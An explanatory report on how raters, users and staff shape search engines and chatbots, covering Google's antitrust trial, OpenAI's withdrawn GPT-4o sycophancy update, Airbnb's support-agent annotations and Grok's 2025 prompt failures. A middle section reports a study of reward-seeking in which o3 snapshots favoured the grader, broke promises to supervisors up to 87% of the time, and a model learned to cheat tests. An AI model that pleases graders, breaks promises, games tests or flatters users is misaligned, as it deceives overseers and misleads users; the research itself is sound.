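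By contrast, OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules, arguing that the right style depends on the user's language, culture and preferences. A rater who has only a prompt and two replies may therefore have little basis for choosing between a brisk answer and a warm one. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. If that's right, raters have to use their own judgment in those cases, and the reward model will learn that judgment along with the rules.

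People outside OpenAI have had some influence on the rules for its models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and changed some passages where they didn't. OpenAI still decides what to adopt, and one of the goals it listed in the *Model Spec* (2025) was to protect itself from legal and reputational harm.

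OpenAI leaves its exact training recipe out of the Spec, so outsiders can read the rules but can't trace how each one affects the model. People also don't apply all of the Spec themselves. In one set of OpenAI's tests, a researcher reviewed the prompts, then a grader model used the Spec and a short note on each prompt to judge whether replies complied.

### Why one judgment affects many answers and leaves no trail

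As in a ranking model, a rater's choice between two replies also affects how the reward model scores other replies, and reinforcement learning carries that effect over to the chatbot. For example, if a rater prefers a reply that admits uncertainty about a medicine to one that sounds confident, the chatbot might also become a little more cautious about tax law.

InstructGPT provides some evidence that the effects of training extend to requests unlike most of the training examples. More than 96% of its training prompts were in English, yet the model could sometimes follow instructions in other languages. It could also answer questions about computer code, which its training data rarely covered.

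The same mixing makes it nearly impossible to trace the chatbot's answer to a tax question back to one rater's judgment. Many thousands of judgments have shaped the chatbot's parameters, some of them in opposite directions, and the text it first trained on has shaped them far more. The straightforward way to measure the influence of one judgment would be to retrain the reward model and the chatbot without it and compare the results, but random variation between training runs could easily hide the difference.

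If a chatbot's reply repeated distinctive wording from a rater's demonstration or rewrite, someone might recognize the source. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the same demonstrations 16 times, and a model can learn an unusual phrase or fact almost word for word from that much repetition. An ordinary preference comparison records only the rater's choice, so it has no wording of the rater's own to repeat.

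### Learning to please the grader

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. One reason it gives is that a model can produce the right replies in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. For example, a model might learn to give whatever the grader will score highly instead of learning to be accurate. Its replies will look like an accurate model's until a grader favors flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because the model's replies were too flattering.

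Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell the habits apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a person, a reward model, an automatic test or a program that monitors the chatbot in use. In this experiment, it was a fictional automatic grader of computer code.

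The researchers took two copies of the same model and trained them further on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing a piece of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. If $f$ is one of the two styles, the measure is

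$$\text{gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader wants } f - \text{rate of } f \text{ when users want } f$$

A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader's preferences over users'. The conflict between the two matters because a model that has information only about the grader's preferences might treat them as evidence of what users like, and adopt the style to help them.

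The method worked fairly well on models that the researchers had trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, it identified that party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed to show that a model trained to please users favored them over the grader, possibly because the training had not fully worked.

The team then tested snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favor tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. Results changed much less for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

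A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a programming task that it could complete only by using it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, give the rates of broken promises, from about 300 trials per condition:

| Snapshot of o3 | Documents: the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: the grader rewards honesty |
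|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents did not teach the late snapshot to deceive, because it already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had trained on any of them. The 9% rate, however, shows how much the model's honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader. In both conditions, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

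These numbers don't show how often the public version of o3 breaks promises, since that version had safety training. They also come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. But the trend fits a second result from Højmark and colleagues. An open model's average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points when another group trained it on programming tasks until it learned to cheat on the tests.

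More ratings of the same kind may not fix the problem. A model that correctly predicts what the grader wants earns the same reward as one that behaves well for its own sake, so the reward does not favor the second. Clearer guidelines and more careful raters would still help, because pleasing the grader and serving the user would then lead to different replies less often.

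## How often are deployed models retrained, and on whose judgments?

Raters' grades help train both search engines and chatbots, but public evidence doesn't establish that these products depend on frequent retraining on those grades. Google updates some of its search data within minutes, based on users' behavior. It also fine-tunes ranking models on raters' grades, though outsiders can't tell how often it adds new grades. Chatbots change when their developers release a new version. The judgments used to train that version may come from raters, users, automatic graders or, in a trial at Airbnb, employees as they answered customers.

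The period that a model's training data covers (the window) is easy to confuse with the time between retrainings (the interval). A company could retrain a model every week on the last 13 months of data, or once a year on the last 30 days. Court documents about Google include several windows but hardly any intervals.

### Click counts that change without retraining

Navboost, Google's store of clicks on past results, covers the most recent 13 months. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, confirmed that figure at the antitrust trial but said the word "trains" might be misleading, according to Search Engine World's *Google’s Search Algorithm*. He called Navboost "just a giant table" of clicks for each query and document, in testimony quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks*. It is not a machine-learning system, so when new clicks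 come in and old ones drop out, the counts change and the ranking can change without any model being trained. Raters' grades matter only for the formulas that turn the counts into scores.

A table covering thirteen months of clicks changes slowly. Thirteen months is about 395 days, so for a query with steady traffic, one day's clicks make up about 0.25% of the total. Even if ten times as many people as usual search on the day of a big event, that day's clicks make up only about 2.5%.

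Google's Glue system extends Navboost to everything on the results page, including images, maps and answer boxes, and records hovers and scrolls as well as clicks. A faster system, Instant Glue, uses the same kinds of signals from only the last 24 hours, with a delay of about ten minutes, according to a 2021 Google document that Oard presented in court.

His slides include an example from another Google document. Someone who searches for "nice pictures" usually wants attractive pictures, so a block of images is a good answer. On the day of an attack in Nice, France, most people who type those words want news and pictures from the city. Instant Glue detects the change in behavior and suppresses the usual image block. Raters could hardly do this, because they would have to receive the query and get their grades back into the system while the news was still breaking.

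Google can do this partly because so many people use it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in its 2025 opinion that 13 months of Google's data are equivalent to more than 17 years of Bing's. A smaller search engine would have to go back much further for the same number of clicks, and many of them would be out of date.

### Models that Google does have to retrain

RankEmbedBERT, which finds documents close in meaning to a query, is a trained model, so new clicks don't affect it until Google retrains it. Nayak agreed in *USA v Google* (2023), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, that Google must retrain it for its training data to reflect fresh events. For example, if a phrase gains a new meaning after training, the model may keep matching it to documents about its old meaning.

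Public sources differ on the period of search logs the model uses. Judge Mehta gave the figure for both RankEmbed and RankEmbedBERT as a redacted percentage of 70 days of logs. The U.S. Department of Justice's notes of its January 2025 call with Nayak mention a sample from a single month. The notes discuss only RankEmbed, so the two figures may describe different versions of the model. Neither figure shows how often the model is retrained.

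The training windows seem to be getting shorter. According to the same notes, Google has increasingly used less data for its machine-learning models, such as 90 or 60 days' worth. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that RankEmbed learned from a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models needed and still produced better results. Retraining on a smaller data set takes less computation, which would allow Google to retrain more often, but it doesn't prove that Google does.

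Nayak testified that some exposure to fresh data is "quite valuable" but that older clicks are sometimes worth more, and gave turkey recipes as an example. This is plausible. Many Americans look for a turkey recipe only before Thanksgiving, so last November's clicks should be a better guide than last week's. When a government lawyer asked whether Google had a way to measure the value of older data, Nayak replied that it had not explicitly measured this.

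Judge Mehta cited a slide on how often Google refreshes components such as Navboost and RankEmbedBERT, but his opinion doesn't give the intervals. He considered freshness important enough to make Google share the data behind Glue and RankEmbed with each qualified competitor at least twice during the six-year judgment. Google has to share basic information about the pages in its index only once. Raters' grades are exempt from sharing, so the ruling doesn't show how quickly they go out of date.

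Raters produce new grades all the time because Google needs them to test changes. The public record doesn't show how many of these are used for training, or how old the grades in a typical training set are. An internal Google document that came up during Nayak's testimony suggests that grades may stay useful longer than clicks. According to the document, DeepRank, another ranking model, can learn the understanding of language and common sense that raters use to "guesstimate relevance", but it has nowhere near enough capacity for all the world knowledge needed to predict what users prefer. The document adds that understanding language takes a modest amount of data, while more data is always better for world knowledge.

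If that's right, most of what a model learns from raters' grades stays true. A grade that helps it recognize "how long to boil eggs" as a request for a number of minutes will be just as useful in five years, while a grade for a page about the best phones may be useless within a year. Google could therefore retrain a model on this month's clicks and then fine-tune it on much older grades, as long as it left out the outdated ones, but whether it does so is unknown.

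Raters also influence many signals that involve no large model. Notes from the U.S. Department of Justice on another call with a Google engineer describe how the company "hand-crafts" almost every signal except RankBrain and DeepRank. For most signals, engineers run a regression on data such as page content, user clicks and raters' labels, fitting a curve that relates one quantity to another. They can inspect the curve and adjust it by hand. An engineer may have little reason to refit a curve that still works.

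### Fox's experiment with less user data

Edward Fox, Google's expert witness, ran the best-known experiment on how much Google's search quality depends on the volume of user data. Google's lawyers asked for the test because the government argued that this volume gave the company an advantage its rivals could not match.

Google made a frozen copy of its search engine, and Fox measured the copy's quality with the version of the IS score that covers the top five positions. Google then retrained six components of the copy with less user data, by a factor of about 20 as Oard recalled, to imitate the amount available to Bing. The score fell by 0.113 points (±0.117), compared with Google's measured lead over Bing of 3.924 points (±0.328).

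Fox concluded that user data explains only about 3% of the lead. The loss was less than a quarter of the half point that Nayak associated with deleting Wikipedia. The margin of error includes zero, so there may be no effect. At the upper end of the margin, the loss would be 0.23 points, or about 6% of the lead.

Oard testified in *U.S.A. et al v. Google LLC* (2023), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. His first objection was that Google had retrained too little of the system. The six components produce 11 of the signals that rank ordinary web links, and Google left another 11 unchanged. Fox estimated that the six accounted for 82% of the effect of user data on web ranking. Oard considered that estimate rough and thought the true share might be anywhere from 70% to 85%.

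That range makes little difference by itself. If the six components account for 70% of the effect, a crude correction raises the loss from 0.113 to about 0.16. The parts of the search engine outside web ranking could matter more. Fox's measure covered the whole results page, but as far as Oard could tell, Google had not retrained the systems that control when images, videos or answer boxes appear. It apparently didn't rebuild its index either. Google uses clicks to learn which kinds of pages are spam and leave them out of the index, and Oard had seen company documents indicating that the index would otherwise need to be twice as large. User data also helps with spelling, because people who mistype a query often soon correct it.

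Oard argued that "teaching to the test" and unequal test conditions had inflated Google's lead over Bing. The objection is reasonable, but under cross-examination in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he acknowledged that he had not calculated how far the 3.9 points overstated the gap. Fox had also written in a reply report that Google had fixed its earlier problems with collecting Bing's pages, although Oard believed this referred to a different fault.

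Oard's remaining objection was that a frozen search engine can't show all the effects of user data. Engineers study queries and clicks to find problems and think of improvements, and that benefit takes years to appear. Instant Glue is useless in a frozen copy because there are no new events for it to react to. Oard also quoted a 2018 Google document warning that raters may not understand technical queries and can't accurately judge how popular something is. A change that made results worse for technical queries, or less reflective of what is popular, might barely affect the IS score.

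Judge Mehta asked what a live-traffic experiment comparing Google and Bing would look like. Oard imagined retraining all of Google's components with about as much data as Bing has and giving the retrained version to one in 20 users. If those users left pages sooner or abandoned the search engine, that would suggest that user data has a substantial effect. Google's lawyer pointed out that Google overtook AltaVista, once the leading search engine, when Google had less user data. Oard agreed that an enormous number of other factors affect quality. But he noted that search engines probably did not use click data until about 2005, so the example is weak evidence of how much user data a modern one needs.

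These objections weaken Fox's conclusion about Bing more than the narrower result that six important components could lose most of their user data with little effect on the IS score. Judge Mehta evidently did not take that result to mean that user data is unimportant, because he found it to be a "critical input" at every stage of the search process.

The experiment is limited as evidence for the claim about editorial judgments, mainly because it varied user data and not ratings. All six components also learn from ratings in some way. If Google retrained them with the same ratings as before, those ratings may have made up for some of the missing clicks. The experiment also changed the amount of data, not how often Google retrained. Google has not published a direct test, which would keep supplying new click data, withhold new ratings from the training sets for a year or two, and measure how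 much worse the results became.

### New facts and new manners in chatbots

Chatbots can use web search to keep up with the news without being retrained. Hearing slides from the U.S. Department of Justice give the example of a model trained in October 2024, whose training data can't include who joined Kendrick Lamar at the Super Bowl halftime show in 2025. The developer could add newer documents and repeat the first round of training, which takes weeks or months, or the chatbot could look up a web page and answer "SZA" right away.

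Looking things up only partly makes up for a model's outdated knowledge. Dai, Teehan and Ren found in 2025 that models with fixed parameters lose more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on news questions within a few years, even when they can retrieve documents. A model may need some background knowledge to understand what it retrieves.

Developers haven't relied on search clicks to fill this gap. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google considered using them in the first round of training for its Gemini models but decided that the benefit wasn't worth the cost. Google does use "Search data" to post-train a version of Gemini that writes AI Overviews, but the government's side never established what this data was, how much there was or how much it mattered.

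Post-training mainly changes how a chatbot replies, such as its tone and how readily it agrees with the user. Developers can post-train a model on new judgments at any time, and in April 2025 OpenAI tried using judgments from its users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI explained a week later in *Expanding on sycophancy* that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately.

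The reasoning for training on user ratings was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to reward replies that agree with them. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy here means flattery and excessive agreement.

An invented example shows how a new signal can have this effect without any change to the old one. Suppose that the total reward for a reply is

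$$R = r_{\text{main}} + w \cdot r_{\text{users}}$$

where $r_{\text{main}}$ is the primary reward, $r_{\text{users}}$ is the predicted approval of users, and $w$ is the weight that the developer gives to that approval. A frank comment on someone's business plan has a main reward of 1.4 and a user reward of 0.1. A gushing one has a main reward of 1.0 and a user reward of 0.9. With $w$ at zero, the frank comment wins by 1.4 to 1.0. With $w$ at 0.6, the gushing one wins by 1.54 to 1.46. The primary signal still favors frankness as strongly as before, but it no longer decides the outcome.

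The update looked good in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test that gave the new version to a small share of users. Experts also tried the model before launch, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *2nd May 2025*). Some of them felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The testers had instructions to focus on tone and style but none explicitly about sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article.

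OpenAI chose good numbers over the vague unease of a few people. It later admitted that this "was the wrong call," as quoted in FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025).

The A/B test was a weak check on this change. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If a model has learned to earn more thumbs-up, a test that counts them will make it look better whether or not its advice has improved. Google has the same problem when it uses raters' grades both to train its search engine and to measure it. In OpenAI's case, people who weren't judging replies by whether they had enjoyed them had the best chance of noticing the fault.

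The Decoder reported that the released model endorsed users' doubts, encouraged impulsive decisions and sometimes fed their anger, and that the memory feature strengthened the effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on April 27 that the company was working on a fix. OpenAI began restoring the previous version the next night. By April 29 it had finished for free users and hoped to finish for paying users that day, according to a post by Altman quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

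Restoring a stored version of a model is much quicker than training a new one, so OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update within days without first working out how to retrain the model. It has since promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch and to add an "alpha" testing phase, according to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a post on DeepLearning.AI's forum.

OpenAI continued to look for new sources of feedback, writing in the explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* that it is "always experimenting with new signals", though "each one has its quirks". The episode shows that a developer can train a leading chatbot on its users' reactions as well as on raters' comparisons. It also makes it hard to argue that users could simply replace raters. If the primary reward signal came largely from raters, as it did for InstructGPT, their judgments had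 been holding the flattery back.

### Airbnb's support staff as annotators

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb tried a different source of judgments: human customer-support workers, the "agents" of the title. When a customer writes in, a retrieval model looks for relevant help pages and policies, a ranking model orders them, and a language model drafts replies. A support worker sees two drafts and decides what to send.

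Airbnb used to improve this system by collecting annotations offline, partly in spreadsheets, and each update took three months. In the pilot, 40 support workers supplied the annotations while handling real cases. They recorded four things:

- which of the two drafts was better, and by how much
- whether they had adopted a draft, and why
- whether the documents behind the draft were relevant
- what information was missing

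An outside rater would often be unable to supply the last item. A worker who has just solved a customer's problem knows which policy the system failed to find, while an outsider reading the conversation later may not know that the policy exists.

The workers annotated more than 5,000 cases, at about 11 a day each. A typical annotation step took one to two minutes, or roughly an hour a day in total, though some steps took far longer. Their productivity stayed close to that of colleagues who weren't annotating. Airbnb then retrained all three models and compared the new versions with the old ones and with models retrained on offline annotations.

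| Measure (0 to 1) | Before | Retrained on offline annotations | Retrained on the pilot's annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top eight documents that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources a person would cite | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
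| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

In a direct comparison, people preferred the new system's replies 60% of the time and the old system's 33% of the time. Support workers also adopted the new system's drafts 4.5% more often.

Retraining on the old kind of annotation would have achieved about 40% to 70% of each gain in the table (middle column). The live annotations were still better on every measure, but the test cases also came from the pilot, which probably favored the models trained on its data.

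Zhao and colleagues report that the new process cut the time between updates from months to weeks. The gains in the table come from comparing two kinds of annotation, not two update intervals. Airbnb may well benefit from updating more often, since its policies and products keep changing, but the pilot did not test that. The pilot was also short and covered only English-language support over a messaging channel where customers expect a reply within hours.

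In two of the smaller experiments, retraining the models on a mixture of old and new annotations, rather than new ones alone, raised the share of relevant documents in the top eight by 4% on recent cases and 8% on older ones. Nayak's point about turkey recipes therefore seems to hold for customer support as well.

The other experiment resembles the GPT-4o episode on a small scale. Training on strong preferences between drafts raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766, but the score for citing the right sources fell from 0.123 to 0.109. The researchers then kept only the cases where the worker had also adopted a draft. Helpfulness fell to 0.718, still above the original 0.694, and the citation score rose to 0.137. A worker who sends a draft to a customer is responsible for it, so adoption is probably a stricter judgment than preference.

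Another language model checked the workers' annotations for consistency and other problems, so the workers did not have the final say over the training data. It removed about 14% of the examples meant for the retrieval and ranking models and 35% of those meant for the model that writes replies.

| System | Source of judgment | Window or interval |
|---|---|---|
| Navboost | Users' clicks; raters' grades tune its formulas | Window of 13 months; interval for retuning the formulas not public |
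| Instant Glue | Users' clicks, hovers and scrolls | Window of 24 hours, with a delay of about ten minutes |
| RankEmbed and RankEmbedBERT | Users' queries and clicks, then raters' grades | Window of 70 days or one month for user data; age of the grades and retraining interval not public |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 update | OpenAI's primary reward signal, plus users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down | A single release, which OpenAI began to withdraw after three days |
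| Airbnb support, before the pilot | Offline annotations | Interval of three months |
| Airbnb support, pilot | Support workers, while handling cases | Interval of weeks |

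## What can staff change without retraining the model?

Even the few weeks between retrainings in Airbnb's pilot would be too long to wait when a search result breaks the law or a chatbot starts praising Hitler. In such cases, companies use overrides: staff can drop a page from the results, correct a fact in a database, rewrite a chatbot's instructions or switch a feature off. These changes can fix a problem quickly, but they can also cause new ones just as fast.

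### Removals and penalties in web search

According to Google's *Maximize access to information*, automated systems handle most content that breaks the rules, and people review what gets past them. Reviewers may block such content in "limited and well-defined situations", but Google says it does not use "human curation to rearrange the results on a page". Google's Danny Sullivan made a similar point in Search Engine Journal's *Google Explains the Process for Rolling Out Changes to Search Results*, saying the company does not solve ranking problems by "manually intervening on a particular search result".

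An employee can remove a page from search results but is not supposed to move it from fifth place to first. Removing a page moves up everything below it, but preferring one of those lower pages is not a sufficient reason to do so. The removed page must have broken a rule or law, or the site's owner must have requested the removal.

Google removes ordinary web results on only a few grounds. It blocks child sexual abuse imagery, spam and some personal information, such as explicit images or details that would help an identity thief. It also removes results to comply with the law, which varies by country. It removes pages after valid US copyright complaints. It removes material that illegally glorifies the Nazi party from its German service and material that unlawfully insults religion from its Indian service. In the EU, people can use the right to be forgotten to ask Google to delist a page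 from searches for their name. Google says it often refuses requests that have no clear basis in law. When it removes something for legal reasons, it tells searchers where possible and reports the removal to Lumen, a database of online takedowns at the Berkman Center for Internet and Society.

A human reviewer at Google can penalize a site for spam, such as buying links or showing Google's crawler a different page from the one visitors get. Google calls this penalty a manual action. The pages rank lower or disappear, and searchers see no sign of the penalty, according to Google's *Manual actions report*. The owner receives a message and can fix the problem and ask for a review, which usually takes days or weeks. A penalty may cover one directory or a whole site. If a large enough share of the sites on a free hosting service are spam, Google may penalize the entire service, including any honest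 sites on it.

In March 2024, Google began imposing these penalties the day after it released new spam policies, and some sites lost all their search traffic (Search Engine Land, 2024). Google sent 2.9 million manual actions over spam in 2020, or about 8,000 a day, which was fewer than in previous years (Search Engine Roundtable). That is a small number compared with the hundreds of billions of pages in Google's index (*How we keep Search relevant and useful*), but it shows that people intervene in search results regularly, despite Google's policy.

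In 2026 Google announced that it may also use spam reports from the public to impose penalties, known as manual actions, according to Search Engine Roundtable. If it does, it sends the text of the report word for word to the site's owner.

### Facts and thresholds that people can edit

Some of Google's factual answers come from the Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things and the connections between them. If it has the wrong closing time for a shop, correcting the record fixes the answer without retraining a model. A record can also affect ordinary search results. For a search about the height of Barack Obama's wife, the Knowledge Graph supplies her name to the rest of the search engine.

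Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that thousands of Google employees and contractors help process the data behind the Knowledge Graph to keep answers accurate and up to date. He did not specify how many of them correct individual facts. The database has five billion entries, so even 10,000 people would have half a million each to check, and software must do most of that work.

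Engineers can have a much broader effect by adjusting a ranking signal. Hyung-Jin Kim, who started Google's page quality team, explained how in the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). Engineers typically put a measurement through an S-shaped function and work out where the threshold should be. In the extreme case, they look at the data and pick the midpoint by hand. One such function is the logistic curve, already familiar from reward models:

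$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x - m)}}$$

Here $x$ is the measurement, $m$ is the midpoint and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose $x$ rates a page's reliability from 0 to 10, $k$ is 2 and $m$ is 5. A page rated 5.5 then gets a signal of 0.73. If an engineer moves the midpoint to 6, that page's signal falls to 0.27, while the signal for a page rated 9 stays above 0.99. The change applies to every page, but nearly all of its effect is on pages with ratings near the midpoint.

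Kim's main argument for setting signals this way was that Google knows what to fix when something breaks. Kim added that Microsoft's machine-learning systems are more complex, which makes faults harder to find. Kim was talking to an expert on Google's side of the antitrust case, so the comparison with Microsoft deserves some caution. But Google does have good tools for tracing a bad ranking. In the January 2025 call, according to U.S. Department of Justice notes, Nayak opened an internal window that shows how each result scored on every top-level signal. An engineer can select two results and see which signals put one above the other.

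Google sometimes adjusts signals in response to media attention, though the examples are blacked out in the public version of Kim's notes. Finding the right threshold is difficult. Kim gave the example of the box that offers help to people who search about suicide, which took "tons of work". If the threshold is too high, the box won't appear for someone in danger, and if it is too low, the box will appear for people looking up the plot of a film.

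### The query "did the Holocaust occur"

Nayak gave an example of a bad result that led to a general change. After reports that Google's top link for "did the Holocaust occur" was to a Holocaust denier, Google "innovated so that reliable, quality results appear first", according to the notes.

Under Google's current policies, staff could not easily have deleted the page. Google bans atrocity denial from search features such as panels, because people may think Google endorses what appears there. The ban doesn't cover ordinary web results, so reviewers would have had no grounds to remove the page unless a local law prohibited it. Staff could have put a museum's page first by hand, but that would have broken the policy against arranging results, and it would not have changed the results for other searches, such as "was the Holocaust real".

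Changing the signals can improve both searches, along with other questions to which one answer is false, but it takes more care. Nayak contrasted the query with "Michael Jordan", where variety is useful because some people want the basketball player and others want someone else of that name. Reducing variety everywhere to get rid of the denier would have made that search worse. The notes don't specify which signals Google changed or mention any test on related queries, so the example is better evidence of how Google approaches such problems than of how well the fix worked.

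### What Google changed in AI Overviews

Google also made general changes after its AI Overviews told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza in May 2024. In Google's *AI Overviews*, the company reported more than a dozen technical improvements. It got better at detecting nonsensical questions, which should not get an Overview. It limited the use of satire and of user posts that might give misleading advice, since the glue suggestion had come from a user post. It also restricted Overviews for queries where they had not proved helpful, and refined when they appear for health topics.

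Google may have trained new detectors for some of these improvements, but it did not need to change the language model that writes the summaries. The improvements affect which pages the model receives and whether a summary appears.

Google also removed some individual Overviews for breaking its content policies. It found violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview. That rate covers content such as harmful or obscene text, not factual mistakes in general. The 2026 Washington University audit suggests that factual mistakes are far more common.

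The removal of the liver-test summaries in January 2026 was much narrower than the changes of 2024, covering only two questions, about the normal range for liver blood tests and for liver function tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) found that by January 13, both searches showed excerpts from ordinary results instead. According to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026), slightly reworded questions could still bring up an Overview, and Google would not comment on individual removals.

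A Google spokesperson disputed part of the criticism, telling Gizmodo that the company's clinicians had reviewed the examples and found the information "not inaccurate" in many instances. This doesn't really answer the complaint, which was mostly about missing context.

### Four ways to change a chatbot's replies

A slightly longer version of the earlier formula for a chatbot's reply helps to show where staff can step in. The probability of a reply $y$ is

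$$P_\theta(y \mid s, d, x)$$

The additions are the system prompt, $s$, and any documents the chatbot has retrieved, $d$. Staff can change both without retraining the model, which would change its parameters, $\theta$.

Staff can edit the system prompt, and the change takes effect from the next message. But an instruction only makes some replies more or less likely, and it can have effects its writer didn't expect. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts and are still just predicting the next word.

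Staff can also control which documents the chatbot retrieves by excluding a source or telling the chatbot not to search. Google's limits on satire and forum posts are a version of this.

Staff can filter messages and replies without changing the model's probabilities. An input filter checks the user's message before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the finished reply before anyone can read it. Either can replace the reply with a refusal. A crude filter that blocked Hitler's name would stop students from getting help with history homework about him and miss hateful remarks that don't mention him.

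Finally, staff can return to an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or restore an old system prompt. A rollback removes any improvements made since then along with the fault.

In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI used most of these tools on its chatbot Grok after two public failures. xAI said both failures had started with changes to Grok's instructions.

### Grok in May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in unrelated conversations on X, including ones about a baseball player and a picture of a dog. *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* describes a user who asked how many times HBO had changed its name and got a short answer followed by a rant about "white genocide". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that when users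 complained, Grok apologized and then brought up South Africa again.

xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that an employee had made to Grok's system prompt early that morning. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in the company's words, as quoted in Associated Press' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025). The employee had got around the usual review. xAI gave no names and did not explain exactly what had changed, as VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* pointed out, so outsiders had to take its account on trust.

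xAI restored the previous prompt, and X appears to have deleted the off-topic replies. IT-Online reported that xAI would also publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. A team would also watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed, according to the same report.

The change may also have affected Grok's answers about the Holocaust. On May 15, one of them cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed. The Decoder suggested that this came from the same altered prompt, which had reportedly instructed Grok to be skeptical of mainstream narratives in general. That's possible, but the evidence for the wording is Grok's description of its instructions, which could be false. xAI did not clarify whether the two incidents were connected. By May 21, Grok's answers on both subjects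 drew on mainstream academic sources.

In a similar case in February, xAI admitted that someone had changed the prompt to shield Musk and Donald Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation, and blamed a former OpenAI employee. Grok's answers about the two stayed softer even after xAI removed the instructions. The Decoder took this as a sign that xAI might also be using controls outside the prompt, such as further training, but different search results could also explain it.

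### Grok in July 2025

The July failure is harder to explain, because Grok had received two sets of questionable instructions within a few days. Over the weekend of July 5, xAI added instructions to the system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

By Tuesday, July 8, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video game character. It made insinuations about an X account because of the surname Steinberg. When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with "this problem", meaning Jews, it answered Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into some of the worst posts, but other posts contained unprompted Nazi references.

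xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day, and NPR reported the weekend update as the apparent cause. Three days later, xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to other code that feeds into Grok had brought back a set of outdated instructions. They were live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. This roughly fits NPR's report that Grok stopped giving text answers on Tuesday afternoon.

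xAI looked for the cause by running ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the fault goes away. The company concluded that three instructions had led Grok to go along with hateful threads when it should have refused. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

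This diagnosis is believable, since matching a post's tone is harmless when the post is about baseball but not when a neo-Nazi wrote it. It is also much more specific than anything developers could work out about a single rater's judgment, because they can rerun the same posts with and without a line of the prompt while the parameters stay fixed. But xAI described its conclusions but not its experimental results. Willison noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people was missing from the published history of Grok's prompts. xAI was updating that history by hand, so its May promise of openness did not help outsiders spot the problem in July.

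According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, the prompt for Grok 4, the next model, still allowed "politically incorrect statements" if Grok could back them up. This supports xAI's version. The company evidently did not think the permission was the main problem, or it wanted to keep it anyway.

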